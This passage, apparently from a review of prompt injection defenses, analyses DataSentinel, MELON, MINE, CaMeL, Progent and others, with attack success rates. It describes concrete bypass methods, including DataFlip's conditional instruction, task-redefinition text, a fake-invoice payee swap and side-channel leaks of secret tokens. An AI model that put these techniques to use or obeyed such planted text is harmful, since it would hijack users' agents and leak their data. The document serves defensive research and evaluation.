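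They also ran three adaptive attacks. Two were handwritten, and the third optimized the whole text using stand-in keys, because the real key was secret. The optimization ran for 50 steps and aimed for an output that matched the key exactly, although the detector passes any output that contains the key. The detector missed at most 6% of the adaptive attacks, except when the user's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), where it missed 87%.

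Liu and colleagues gave a reasonable explanation for the exception. If the attacker only wants a wrong answer to the user's own question, the text doesn't need to contain a separate instruction, and the attack becomes an ordinary adversarial example. They concluded that DataSentinel works as long as the attacker's task differs from the user's.

#### The detector also reads the key

Three months later, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, got past the detector without learning the key. Their attack, DataFlip, plants an instruction that tells the model to repeat something if the surrounding text asks for that, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The detector's prompt contains such a request, so the detector returns the key and the program passes the text to the main model. The main model's prompt contains no such request,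 so it carries out the attacker's task.

DataFlip reduced the detection rate to as low as 1.5% and got the main model to carry out the planted task in up to 88% of cases, though these two results may come from different tests. The attack did not use model weights or optimization.

Keeping the key secret did not help, because the program writes it into the detector's input next to the attacker's text, and the attacker only has to ask the detector to repeat it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that no amount of training solves this, because a detector that ignores planted instructions returns the key and misses the attack, while one that follows them returns whatever the attacker asks for, including the key. Liu and colleagues had made their detector especially likely to follow planted instructions, which made DataFlip easier.

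Liu and colleagues had tried two handwritten attacks in their own evaluation, one of which used almost the same conditional instruction. The idea was right, but the attack did poorly, and they concluded that the detector could withstand it. A detector for altered speech recordings, one of the thirteen conference defenses, had a similar history. Its developers had written an attack close to the correct one, but it failed on some recordings even when allowed unlimited changes. They should have recognized from this that the attack was faulty.

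#### Redefining the task

Nasr and colleagues defeated DataSentinel without a conditional instruction. They used two tasks from the original evaluation, sentiment analysis and spam detection. The model received one as its task, and the attacker placed text in front of the data to make the model perform the other. Their learned attacker reached over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task whichever of the two it was, about what an undefended model achieves. Its texts got past the detector every time.

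In one successful text, the attacker describes the job as classifying messages as spam or normal, and treats a message's sentiment as evidence for that decision. The attacker never tells the model to drop its task, and even says the task has not changed. Liu and colleagues had expected an injected task to appear as a competing command that would distract the detector from the key, but this one looked like a clarification.

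The two tasks were different, so the attack falls within the claim Liu and colleagues made, and DataSentinel is broken. The harm in this test was mild, since the attack only produced a spam label in place of a sentiment label, but the detector would have the same blind spot in an agent with a payment tool.

### Running the agent twice

*MELON* (2025) introduces a defense for agents that use tools. Its developers call it provable in the title. The defense runs the agent normally and records its tool calls, then runs it again on the same tool outputs but replaces the user's request with a neutral one that usually needs no tools, such as a request for a summary. If both runs produce the same tool call, the defense treats the call as the result of an instruction in the tool outputs and flags it.

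In the secretary's case, the agent reads the inbox during the normal run and then calls the calendar tool to rename Friday's meeting. In the second run, the agent is asked only to summarize the emails. If it still tries to rename the meeting, the instruction to do so must have come from one of the emails.

The program compares the tool calls in the normal run with those in the second run and raises an alarm if any call appears in both. It therefore misses a malicious call that appears only in the normal run. Any guarantee for such a comparison can cover only planted texts that work the same way whatever the user has asked for.

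Nasr and colleagues ran their evolutionary search against *MELON* on Llama 3.3 70B without giving it any information about the defense, and it succeeded in 76% of cases. It still found texts that triggered the malicious call when the user's real request was present but not in MELON's second run, which leaves that request out. This can happen because many successful injections look like a step towards the user's goal, and the second run doesn't include that goal.

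They then gave the language model that writes the attack texts a full description of *MELON* and its implementation. It soon wrote texts that told any system summarizing the file to ignore the planted instructions and produce only a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%. The same search had succeeded every time on this model without a defense, so *MELON* stopped about a quarter of attacks when the attacker didn't know the method and about 5% when the attacker did. People in the public contest also found 69 successful injections.

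DataFlip and this attack use the same trick. Both target defenses that expose the outside text to a trial run. The trial looks different from the real task, so the attacker can write text that passes the trial. Changing the neutral request would help only until attackers guessed the new one, and they don't need its exact words to write a condition that covers most trial runs.

*MELON* still looks strong in static tests. In 2026 tests on InjecAgent's direct-harm cases, five kinds of static attack succeeded against it 0.5% of the time on one model and 8.5% on another.

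### A current defense and its self-test

Those tests come from *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026), which proposes a different kind of defense. MINE keeps the parts of a document most relevant to the user's question and discards the rest, rather than trying to recognize attacks. The assumption is that a planted instruction usually has little to do with the question.

The program splits the document into pieces of at least 50 characters, usually a sentence or two. An embedding model turns the question and each piece into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then looks for the set of pieces $S$ that maximizes

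$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1-s(S)^2\big)-0.4\,V(S),$$

where $s(S)$ is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen pieces, and $V(S)$ measures how widely the pieces are scattered around that average. A set with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.22 on the first term, and one with a similarity of 0.2 scores only 0.02. An advertisement for shoes in an article about a palace would lower the similarity and increase the scatter. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the program gives each piece a weight, improves all the weights together in 20 steps, and keeps the pieces with the highest weights. It keeps five for short documents and 40 for long ones.

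On short documents, five fixed attacks succeeded against MINE about 0.5% of the time on average on each of three models. On documents of about 4,000 words, the average was between 0.4% and 1.6%. When there was no attack, 92.2% of answers were correct with MINE and 92.5% without it.

Phan and colleagues also designed and ran one adaptive attack. Their attacker knows the algorithm and all its settings. The attack hides the malicious instruction inside a passage on the same topic as the document, written so that the program cannot split the instruction from the text around it. It places two such passages, one at each end of the document. One is a rewrite that they optimized against the filter, and the other leads into the instruction through a natural-sounding change of topic.

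They tested it on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with 694 questions, each with a short and a long version of the document:

| | Short documents | Long documents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, MINE | 0.55% | 0.43% |
| Adaptive attack, MINE | 4.76% | 23.20% |
| Adaptive attack, no defense | 90.20% | 98.85% |
| Correct answers with MINE under the adaptive attack | 85.45% | 65.13% |

This was a better test than many of the earlier ones because the attack targets the assumption MINE depends on, and Phan and colleagues report the unfavourable 23.20% in their introduction and conclusion. The result also shows that MINE does not work equally well on short and long documents, although the fixed attacks had suggested it did. MINE clearly helps a great deal against this particular attack.

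Phan and colleagues call MINE the only defense that stays usable under a fully adaptive attacker, but their results support a narrower claim. They tested one attack design on one model, and they describe no search that rewrites the text after seeing the model's answer. Another attacker could combine the two hiding methods differently or make many attempts. The adaptive test also covers only questions about documents. The attack success rates against MINE on agents, 0.1% and 2.1%, come only from fixed attacks, although Phan and colleagues had to change how the program splits and selects text for those tests. The 4.76% and 23.20% are therefore lower limits, and nobody yet knows how far they are below the true rates.

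The earlier failures are a reason to expect higher rates, but not to assume that MINE will collapse. Its filter constrains the attacker, who must plant text relevant to a question he may not know. Guessing the likely questions is easy for an attacker who writes a page about a single building, but much harder for one who plants a sentence in a long report that people consult for many reasons. An outside group could measure how much knowing the question helps by running the evolutionary search with the filter's weights and the model's answers as feedback, once with the user's question and once without it.

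## Defenses that do not depend on recognizing the attack

MINE, DataSentinel and the detectors before them stop the attacks that their developers thought of, and one new attack can undo the result. A few defenses come with an argument that covers every attack in a stated set, including attacks that nobody has written yet. The best-known example for images is randomized smoothing, and for agents it is CaMeL, which limits what a deceived model can do. *MELON* also claims such an argument in its title, but for a much narrower set of attacks. If the argument's assumptions hold, no attack in the stated set can succeed, so the cycle of defense and attack ends there. Attackers can still work outside the set or make one of the assumptions false.

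### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any image classifier into a steadier one. To label an image, the program makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the majority label stays the same for every altered image closer to the original than

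$$R=\frac{s}{2}\big(F(p_A)-F(p_B)\big).$$

Here $F$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a share $p$ of the distribution lies below $F(p)$. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

Suppose $s$ is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies come out as "cat" and 10% as "dog". $F(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $F(0.1)$ is −1.28, so $R$ is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

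The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced those percentages. When an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, by $r/s$ standard deviations. In the worst case, every copy labelled "cat" lies on the side that the cloud is moving away from. The share of "cat" then falls to the part of the bell curve below $F(p_A)-r/s$. For a move of 0.3, that is the part below 0.68, or 75%. For a move of 0.64, it is exactly half, and "dog" has the other half. No classifier with the same starting percentages can do worse, so these limits hold whatever method the attacker uses to choose the move.

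Random resizing worked only as long as its randomness disrupted the attack. Smoothing does not hide anything from attackers, who may know the network, the noise level and the formula, and may average over as many random draws as they like.

The program can only estimate $p_A$. In the original experiments it classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower estimate, which left a chance of at most 0.1% that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, this estimate is 0.99993, so with $s$ at 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9.

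### What the certificate covers

A radius of 0.5 is smaller than it sounds. Changing all 3,072 values of a small colour picture by 8/255 moves the picture a distance of 1.74, and the same change to a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels moves it 12.2. If an attacker spreads a distance of 0.5 evenly across that photograph, he can change each value by only a third of one step out of 255. The proof also covers an attacker who changes a single value by half its range.

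A larger radius needs more noise, which lowers accuracy. With $s$ at 0.5, the typical random change to a pixel value is half the full range, so the classifier has to recognize objects through heavy noise. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reached 71% at the same radius in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by first cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. Their accuracy was about 83% without an attack, but certified accuracy fell to 54% at a radius of 1 and about 30% at 2. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Huanran Chen and colleagues (2024) certified more than 70% at 0.5 in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust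 Classifiers*.

These figures are minimums for all attacks within the radius, whereas accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack is a maximum that a better attack may lower. But a certificate guarantees only that nearby images get the same label, not that the label is right. In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made large, smooth changes to an image's colours and brightness until the classifier gave a wrong label with a large certificate. The altered images still looked natural, but the theorem held because the changes were far outside the radius. A program that used large certificates to identify unaltered images would have accepted these altered ones.

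### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which applies a much older idea from computer security. Its design assumes that outside text will sometimes deceive a language model, so ordinary program code around the model enforces the limits. Suppose a school secretary asks her agent to find Friday's menu in the caterer's latest email and send it to the head teacher.

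1. A first language model, the privileged one, receives only the secretary's request and the list of tools. It writes a short program that searches the inbox, extracts the menu, looks up the head teacher's address in the staff directory, and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs that program line by line. The privileged model never reads the caterer's email.
3. Where the program has to get a menu out of free text, a second model, the quarantined one, reads the email and returns the menu. It has no tools.
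4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from two others inherits both labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with written policies, such as a rule that the recipient's address must come from the user or the staff directory.

An instruction in the brochure to rename Friday's meeting now has no effect, even if it completely misleads the quarantined model, because no line of the program accesses the calendar.

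Fixing the plan in advance isn't enough on its own. Suppose the privileged model had written a program that takes the head teacher's address from the caterer's email. The caterer could then supply his own address, and the agent would send him the menu, or something more sensitive, while following the plan exactly. With labels, the address is marked as coming from an outside email, so the policy rejects it as a recipient.

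Narisetty and colleagues cite the CaMeL developers' report that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within its threat model. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Somebody also has to write the policies for every set of tools, and these figures don't include that work.

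### Why the 2025 re-tests left out plan-first defenses

Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses in 2025 but did not attack CaMeL or two similar ones, Tool Filter and IPIGuard. In most of the AgentDojo cases they had chosen, these three systems finish the plan before the agent reads any planted text, so attacks are guaranteed to fail. Their search would have produced an attack success rate near zero without testing the defenses.

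Five of the researchers who wrote that study, including Carlini and Tramèr, had also built CaMeL. They had a sound reason for leaving it out, and they did not present the omission as a success for CaMeL. They called such defenses "not a panacea" because these defenses suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce utility. To test the defenses properly, they advise choosing cases where the agent's next action depends partly on what it reads, and AgentDojo has few of those.

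### Progent's rules on tool calls

*Progent* (2025) is a lighter design that checks each tool call against a list of rules before the call runs. A rule allows or forbids a tool and can restrict its arguments. For the secretary's original request, to summarize her email and enter any appointments, the rules might allow reading the inbox and adding calendar entries but forbid payments. If a call breaks a rule, Progent takes a fallback action, such as returning an error. Progent can run as a relay between an existing agent and its language model, so a company can add it without rewriting the agent.

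People can write the rules, or Progent can have a language model write them for each request. The model receives the tool descriptions and the user's query, and restricts every tool to what the query needs. After a tool call, one prompt has the model decide whether the result calls for new rules, and a second has it write them. This keeps the agent useful when a task needs an unforeseen tool, but it also lets text that an attacker may have written influence the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies this update step as what Progent's security mainly depends on. An attacker has to mislead the model at both prompts, but if he succeeds, the update loosens the restrictions meant to stop him.

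Progent's developers reported that it reduced the success rate of attacks fixed in advance from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench, another collection of agent tests. They also attacked Progent's update step with texts designed to win wider permissions, and simulated a user who approves every change. Those attacks succeeded in roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of cases.

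Progent checks the value of an argument but, unlike CaMeL, does not track where that value came from. If a rule allows payments to any account, a payment to the attacker's account passes.

### Two re-tests of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the developers' adaptive test on a different model, the small open Qwen2.5-7B. They took the first eight user tasks in three AgentDojo environments, paired each with every attacker goal, and ran each combination three times. Their adaptive text presented the malicious action as a harmless step that someone had already authorized, so that Progent's update model would allow it.

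| Environment | No defense, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The reduction from 25.8% to 4.2% is convincing for the fixed attack. The 2.6% is weak evidence about adaptive attackers, because an adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one has probably lost some of its force. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that the polite disguise aimed at the rule-writing model also made the text less persuasive to the agent. An attacker who used the better of the two texts in each environment would have averaged at least 4.8%. The samples are also small. Eight tasks and five goals make 40 Slack cases, so the drop from 10.8% to 4.2% is between two and three cases per run.

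The zeros for the workspace don't show that Progent works there, because no attack succeeded without it either. In one typical case, the small model read the planted text while counting appointments, ignored it, and answered the question. Narisetty and colleagues also say they didn't run a gradient attack on the model's weights or an attack that reaches its goal using only tools the rules already allow. Their results have not been peer-reviewed, and they used the same small model to write the rules, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o.

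Progent also reduced the share of user tasks the agent finished under the fixed attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and it required about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

All four researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents on the same principle as Progent, so they have a commercial reason to want this kind of defense to work. Their caveats are more credible because each one weakens a result that would help them sell their tools, but somebody else still needs to repeat the favourable result.

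*AutoDojo* provides a second test, using a search instead of a single text. An optimizing model rewrites the injection over six rounds, with only the number of successful cases as feedback. Against a GPT-4o mini agent with Progent, the attack succeeded in 7.7% of 389 cases, compared with 52.4% without a defense. The best of four earlier adaptive attacks succeeded in 5.1% with the same budget. The search added little to what the fixed template had already achieved against Progent, but it raised the success rate from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, a plan-first defense in which a language model judges departures from the plan. *AutoDojo* found that its attacks generally gained more against defenses that rely on a learned component while the agent runs.

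CaMeL was the most effective defense in that comparison, but it also reduced utility the most on four of the five models tested. Progent reduced utility by at most 7 percentage points.

The 7.7% is again a lower limit, because *AutoDojo*'s attacker did not know which defense the agent ran and searched against a cheaper rule-writing model than the one in the final test. Narisetty and colleagues' attacker knew how Progent works but tried only one template. Neither test combined knowledge of the defense with a search, the combination that broke *MELON* in 95% of cases. Several of the people behind *AutoDojo* also built DRIFT and the newer defense ROPE, both of which they tested alongside Progent and CaMeL.

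### When the data has to steer the action

The agent can't fully plan the secretary's original request before reading the emails, because they determine whether it should add an entry to her calendar, and which one. If the caterer writes that a tasting will take place on Thursday at 3, the agent should probably enter it, but the text would look the same if he had invented the meeting to keep her out of the office. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks of this kind the deepest open problem for defenses that control actions.

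*AutoDojo* measured how much this matters by grouping user tasks according to what they leave open. Some requests specify the action and all its details, some specify the action but leave details such as the payee to a document, and some leave even the action open, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list. Without a defense, the fixed template succeeded against GPT-4o mini in 43.3%, 63.9% and 87.5% of cases respectively.

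In one of its cases, an attack succeeds without giving the agent any instructions. The user asks a banking agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The attacker's text makes the file look like an ordinary invoice, with the attacker's account as the payee and a notice that the payment details have changed. The PIGuard detector found nothing to remove, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled. Any defense that lets the agent pay bills has to allow a payment here, and the only suspicious thing about the account number is who wrote it. CaMeL's labels can flag the number's source, but they would also flag the account number on every honest invoice that arrives by email, so the interpreter has to ask the user or refuse.

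Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attacker's success rate at or below 11% in all three groups. But on many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT permitted only tools that read data, which prevented the agent from making harmful changes and also from doing what the user asked. Only four of the 57 user tasks in the three AgentDojo environments tested are of the most open kind, so an average over all 57 barely reflects these failures.

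AgentDyn makes such tasks the whole benchmark. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as ones that need planning along the way. They wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and paired them with attacker goals to make 560 cases. Every task needs the agent to adjust its plan, and every one includes at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. An average task takes 7.1 steps with about 33 tools available, against 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Each cell below gives the share of tasks solved without an attack, then the attack success rate:

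| Defense | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% / 38% | 52% / 21% | 60% / 12% |
| CaMeL | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Progent | 7% / 2% | 25% / 2% | 13% / 0% |
| DRIFT | 30% / 1% | 37% / 1% | 33% / 3% |

CaMeL's zero attack success on AgentDyn is as uninformative as the zero from a model too weak to carry out the attacker's task, because the agent completed no tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed program, which the privileged model writes before it can know that a login code will arrive by email. The missing policies may have contributed. *AutoDojo* left out a test of CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would need many policies written specially for the new tools. The agents in AgentDyn were also told to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which is CaMeL's usual response to a doubtful action. This suggests that CaMeL,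 as released, can't do these tasks unattended.

Progent's loss has a different cause. With so many tools, the rule-writing model often gave the wrong permissions, and the errors added up until it had blocked almost every useful tool. Longer tasks alone would not explain this. On AgentDojo, Progent kept roughly nine tenths of an agent's usefulness over 3.5 steps. At the same error rate per step, it would keep about eight tenths over 7.1 steps, but with GPT-4o it kept one eighth.

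AgentDyn's attack rates are much less informative than its utility figures. The attack is AgentDojo's fixed template, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models and that they mainly wanted to measure usefulness. Several of them also built DRIFT, which did best among the defenses that restrict the agent's actions. Meta SecAlign was more useful still, solving 55% of tasks. The template attack succeeded against it 9% of the time, whereas the evolutionary search had broken it in 96% of AgentDojo cases.

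### Harm without a forbidden action

CaMeL and Progent act when the agent calls a tool, so neither protects the text the agent writes. A planted paragraph may lead the agent to tell the secretary that the inspector's visit has moved to next month. The agent makes no tool call, and she misses the visit. CaMeL's developers state that it does not aim to stop such attacks, and Progent has the same limit. This limit matters more as people act on summaries without opening the originals.

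Information can also leak through a side channel, an observable effect of a program that reveals a private value without sending it. For example, if a program fetches a web page once for every unread message, the page's owner can count the visits and learn how many unread messages there are. Tracking labels doesn't catch this because the number is never passed as an argument. The CaMeL paper demonstrates a leak of this general kind in its own system, and another in which planted text causes an error that depends on private data. The error stops the program, and an outsider can notice that a later request never arrived. The paper also discusses a timing leak, which CaMeL's implementation reduces, and concludes that CaMeL remains vulnerable to side channels.

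The last way an attack can get through is a wrong label on the data. CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy, so if the secretary copies the caterer's brochure into her request, the privileged model reads the planted sentence and may write the renaming into the plan. Every check then runs correctly but relies on the wrong label. In FIDES, a related system that labels data for agents, data counts as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they compared fully specifies how to assign the first labels, such as whether one email header or one paragraph of a forwarded message counts as outside text.

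### An output filter for secrets

Some harms are simple enough for ordinary code to check exactly. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an authentication token, in the system prompt of a Gemini 2.5 Pro model and had an attacking program try to extract them. In each round, the program sent ten texts, kept the best five, and rewrote them based on the model's replies. This attack is closely related to prompt injection, but it comes from the user rather than from text planted in data the model reads.

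Most defenses looked good after 25 rounds, but over longer runs, each defense that relied on the model or on screening its input allowed a near-complete leak when used alone. Input screening lasted 39 rounds, security rules in the prompt 49, delimiters 84, an instruction hierarchy written into the prompt 247, and security rules repeated at both ends of the prompt 277. In most cases, the score stayed near zero and then jumped in a single round.

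The defense that held was an output filter, a few lines of code that block a reply if it contains pieces of the secret instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Their description gives six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would be 30,000, so 15,000 may be the figure for each of the two set-ups with the filter.)

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the scoring method use nearly the same test. The scoring method counted a leak only if the reply contained a secret, the assistant's name or a run of at least seven words from the instructions, in the original spelling. The filter blocked replies that contained such text. A reply that put spaces between the letters of a secret, or encoded it, would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues list this weakness under future work.

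Even a filter that catches every exact copy of the token leaves a side channel. An attacker could tell the model to print the token only if its first letter comes before "n", and learn the answer from whether the filter blocks the reply. Recovering a 20-character token drawn from 64 symbols would take 120 such answers, or twelve rounds at the study's pace, if the model cooperates and the block is visible. Deep and colleagues saw attackers beat other defenses in a similar way, by watching how refusals changed.

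They also tested all the other defenses together without the filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, and the highest score was 0.10. A single complete secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret came out in its original spelling in this test either. This result weakens the claim that only the filter works, although it comes from a single long run. Most of the group work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and their paper recommends such testing before companies open these systems to the public. Their best advice, which doesn't require buying a product, is to keep the token in the program and never give it to the model, so that attackers can't extract it from the model.

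### What the two guarantees assume

Randomized smoothing protects a model's answer only when there is a limit on what the attacker can change in the input. CaMeL can work without a limit on what the attacker writes because it restricts the effects of the model's mistakes rather than trying to prevent them.

| | Randomized smoothing | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The same label for every image within distance $R$ | No tool call that the plan or the policies exclude |
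| Assumptions | The attacker stays within $R$ | The request, labels, policies and interpreter are sound |
| Main cost | Accuracy on all images, and many runs per image | Tasks that depend on what the agent reads |
| Next target | Larger or different changes | Allowed actions, misleading text, side channels, wrong labels, the user's approval |

The defender can enforce CaMeL's assumptions but not those behind a certificate for images. An attacker can put a sticker on the object or change the lighting, which can change the photograph by more than a distance of 0.5, and the certificate then no longer applies. CaMeL's assumptions concern the defender's own software. A company can control who writes to its staff directory and which tools the agent has, and it can have someone review the policies. For agents with a few well-defined jobs, such as sending a menu to a colleague, this makes CaMeL's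 guarantee much more useful in practice than a certificate for images.

When one of its assumptions fails, CaMeL can fail the same way every time. For example, if a single policy accepts addresses from outside emails, every attacker who discovers it can exploit it reliably. A smoothed classifier, by contrast, may still label many images correctly somewhat beyond its certified radius.

The assumption about the user's approval is the hardest of these to check. CaMeL and several related systems ask the user when an action depends on outside data, so an attacker can try to deceive the user as well as the model. The secretary sees a reasonable-looking question about adding a tasting on Thursday, after answering a dozen like it that morning. Narisetty and colleagues propose that evaluators count how often a defense asks and attack the approval step directly. The June test did neither. In their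 own tests, Progent's developers simulated the careless user as one who always agreed.

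## Which evaluation rules carried over and which were learned again

CaMeL's guarantee comes from its design. Almost every other defense against prompt injection has only test results to support it, so readers have to judge the tests. By 2019, image researchers had learned from their own mistakes how to run such tests, but most prompt injection papers of 2024 and 2025 repeated those mistakes. Some of the image advice, though, depends on a limit to how much an attacker may change the input, and researchers have never agreed on one for text.

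### The 2019 guide and the lessons of 2025

Carlini and colleagues published their guide as a document that other researchers could keep revising. One of its nine authors was Nicolas Papernot, whose defense, defensive distillation, Carlini and Wagner had broken. The guide has 25 checks, grouped into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases. The first check is not to follow the list mindlessly, since a useless defense could pass all the others. Some developers had misused the shorter 2018 list of warning signs by following it mindlessly.

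Several of the checks guard against an attack that is weaker than it looks:

- If doubling the number of attack steps raises the success rate, the attack had not finished.
- Developers should not test only with the attack they used in training.
- A newly invented attack should first succeed against a defense that others have already broken.
- A comparison with an earlier defense should use the best attack on it. If a re-test lowered its accuracy from 99% to 80%, the right figure is 80%.

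Nasr and colleagues drew four lessons from breaking twelve defenses in 2025. One of them, a warning about small static tests, repeats the 2019 advice and adds a reason. Many prompt injection defenses learn from examples of known attacks, so a fixed test made of similar texts mostly measures how well the model has memorized them. In other uses of machine learning, an overfitted model still has some value on familiar cases, but an attacker can avoid those cases.

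Nasr and colleagues are more cautious about automated attacks than the 2019 advice was. Carlini and colleagues could recommend a starting attack for each common way of measuring a change to an image, such as PGD for the $\ell_\infty$ bound. Nasr and colleagues found nothing as reliable for text. An automated search can show that a defense is broken, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that the defense works, so they warn developers not to make beating any particular search their goal.

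The other two lessons are that people remain effective attackers and that language models make unreliable judges. Neither has a counterpart among the 25 checks. Programs were far better than people at altering images to fool classifiers, and checking whether a classifier returned the right label takes no judgment.

Nasr and colleagues also write that adaptive testing of language model defenses is in a worse state than adversarial machine learning was a decade ago. That seems too harsh, because Tramèr and colleagues counted almost no new image defenses with an adaptive test in 2017, whereas the developers of DataSentinel, Progent and Gemini all ran adaptive attacks in 2025. The criticism is fair if the comparison is with 2020, when nearly every new image defense had such a test.

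### Two new defenses and their tests

Anyone who published a defense in 2026 had access to the 2025 re-test. A few papers show which habits changed, though not what most researchers now do.

*ReasAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small Llama model to reason before it answers. The model breaks the input into subtasks, looks for instructions that conflict with the user's request, and then completes the request. At each reasoning step, a second model scores three candidates and keeps the best.

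ReasAlign addresses a weakness of Meta SecAlign, which tends to ignore every instruction in outside data. If a user asks an agent to complete the tasks in Alice's email, the agent has to follow the email's instructions. On CyberSecEval2, a benchmark where outside data often contains useful instructions, ReasAlign solved 94.6% of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 56.4% for Meta SecAlign and 78.2% for the undefended model. Attacks on ReasAlign succeeded in 3.6% of cases.

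All of those attacks existed before the defense did. Li and colleagues reject as unrealistic a threat model in which the attacker can change the agent's surroundings at will. Their attacker can only plant text through public channels such as emails and product reviews. It is sensible to limit where the attacker can write, but this doesn't limit what the text can say, so it does not justify testing only with fixed texts. Someone could write a review designed to mislead the reasoning steps, for instance by presenting the malicious action as part of what the user asked for, a disguise that has worked against many other defenses.

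Gong, Wang and Liu (2026) did more to attack their own defense in *LocalAlign*. They noticed that Meta SecAlign had trained on injected tasks whose answers were far from the right one. In their example, the user asks whether a forecast says sunny or cloudy, the correct reply is "True", and the injected command asks for a multiplication whose answer is 98. A model can learn to avoid replies that far off without learning to ignore injected commands. LocalAlign has a language model write injected commands whose answers are wrong but close to the right one, such as a question about rain that leads to "False". Its training puts more weight on the examples where the model separates the two answers least well.

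On Qasper, a set of questions about long documents, the best of five handwritten attack templates succeeded in 45% of cases against Meta SecAlign and 7% against LocalAlign. Another fixed test was enough to expose the weakness in Meta SecAlign, the older defense, because the test data differed from the defense's training data.

For a stronger test, Gong and colleagues assumed the attacker had the model's weights and ran GCG, a gradient search. Plain GCG succeeded in 26.9% of cases against the undefended model, compared with 89.4% for handwritten templates. Under the 2019 rules, an attack that does so much worse despite having more access is badly run, so its 0% success rate against LocalAlign is not evidence that the defense works. A second version, adapted to imitate the markers that separate commands from data, succeeded in 92.3% of cases against the undefended model, 2.4% against Meta SecAlign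 and 0.48% against LocalAlign. These percentages fit the usual set of 208 cases, in which the last two would be five successes and one.

The adapted attack targets the markers, which LocalAlign shares with earlier defenses, but not LocalAlign's new idea of training on nearly right answers. Gong and colleagues also plot the attack's loss, which stays high against LocalAlign, as evidence that the model is hard to attack. SecAlign's developers drew the same conclusion from the same kind of plot in 2024, and others then found successful attacks with different search methods.

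### One platform for many defenses

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, built a platform on which researchers can run many attacks and defenses against the same data. They list eight earlier benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and classify the attacks in all eight as static. Their own attack adapts. A small language model rewrites the planted instruction in ten styles, such as an author's note or a system update, and tries several versions of each. If none works, it revises them according to what happened:

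1. If the defense detected or removed the text, the next version is less conspicuous.
2. If the model ignored the text, the next version is more forceful.
3. If the cause is unclear, the attacking model studies the response and guesses.

The table gives averages over 13 datasets of questions, summaries and code. The template is the strongest handwritten one, and "normal use" is the score on the user's task when there is no attack.

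| Defense | Normal use | Template succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++, Meta SecAlign's training recipe | 58% | 7% | 21% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 1% |

PISanitizer, an earlier defense from Geng's own group, removes suspicious text before the model reads it. On the template it looks like the best choice, with no loss of normal use. Attention Tracker stopped every kind of attack because it blocked most harmless documents too. The 21% attack success rate against SecAlign++ is a lower bound, since the attacking model has only 4 billion parameters. PISmith, a learned attacker also from Geng's group, succeeded almost every time against a model trained with SecAlign++.

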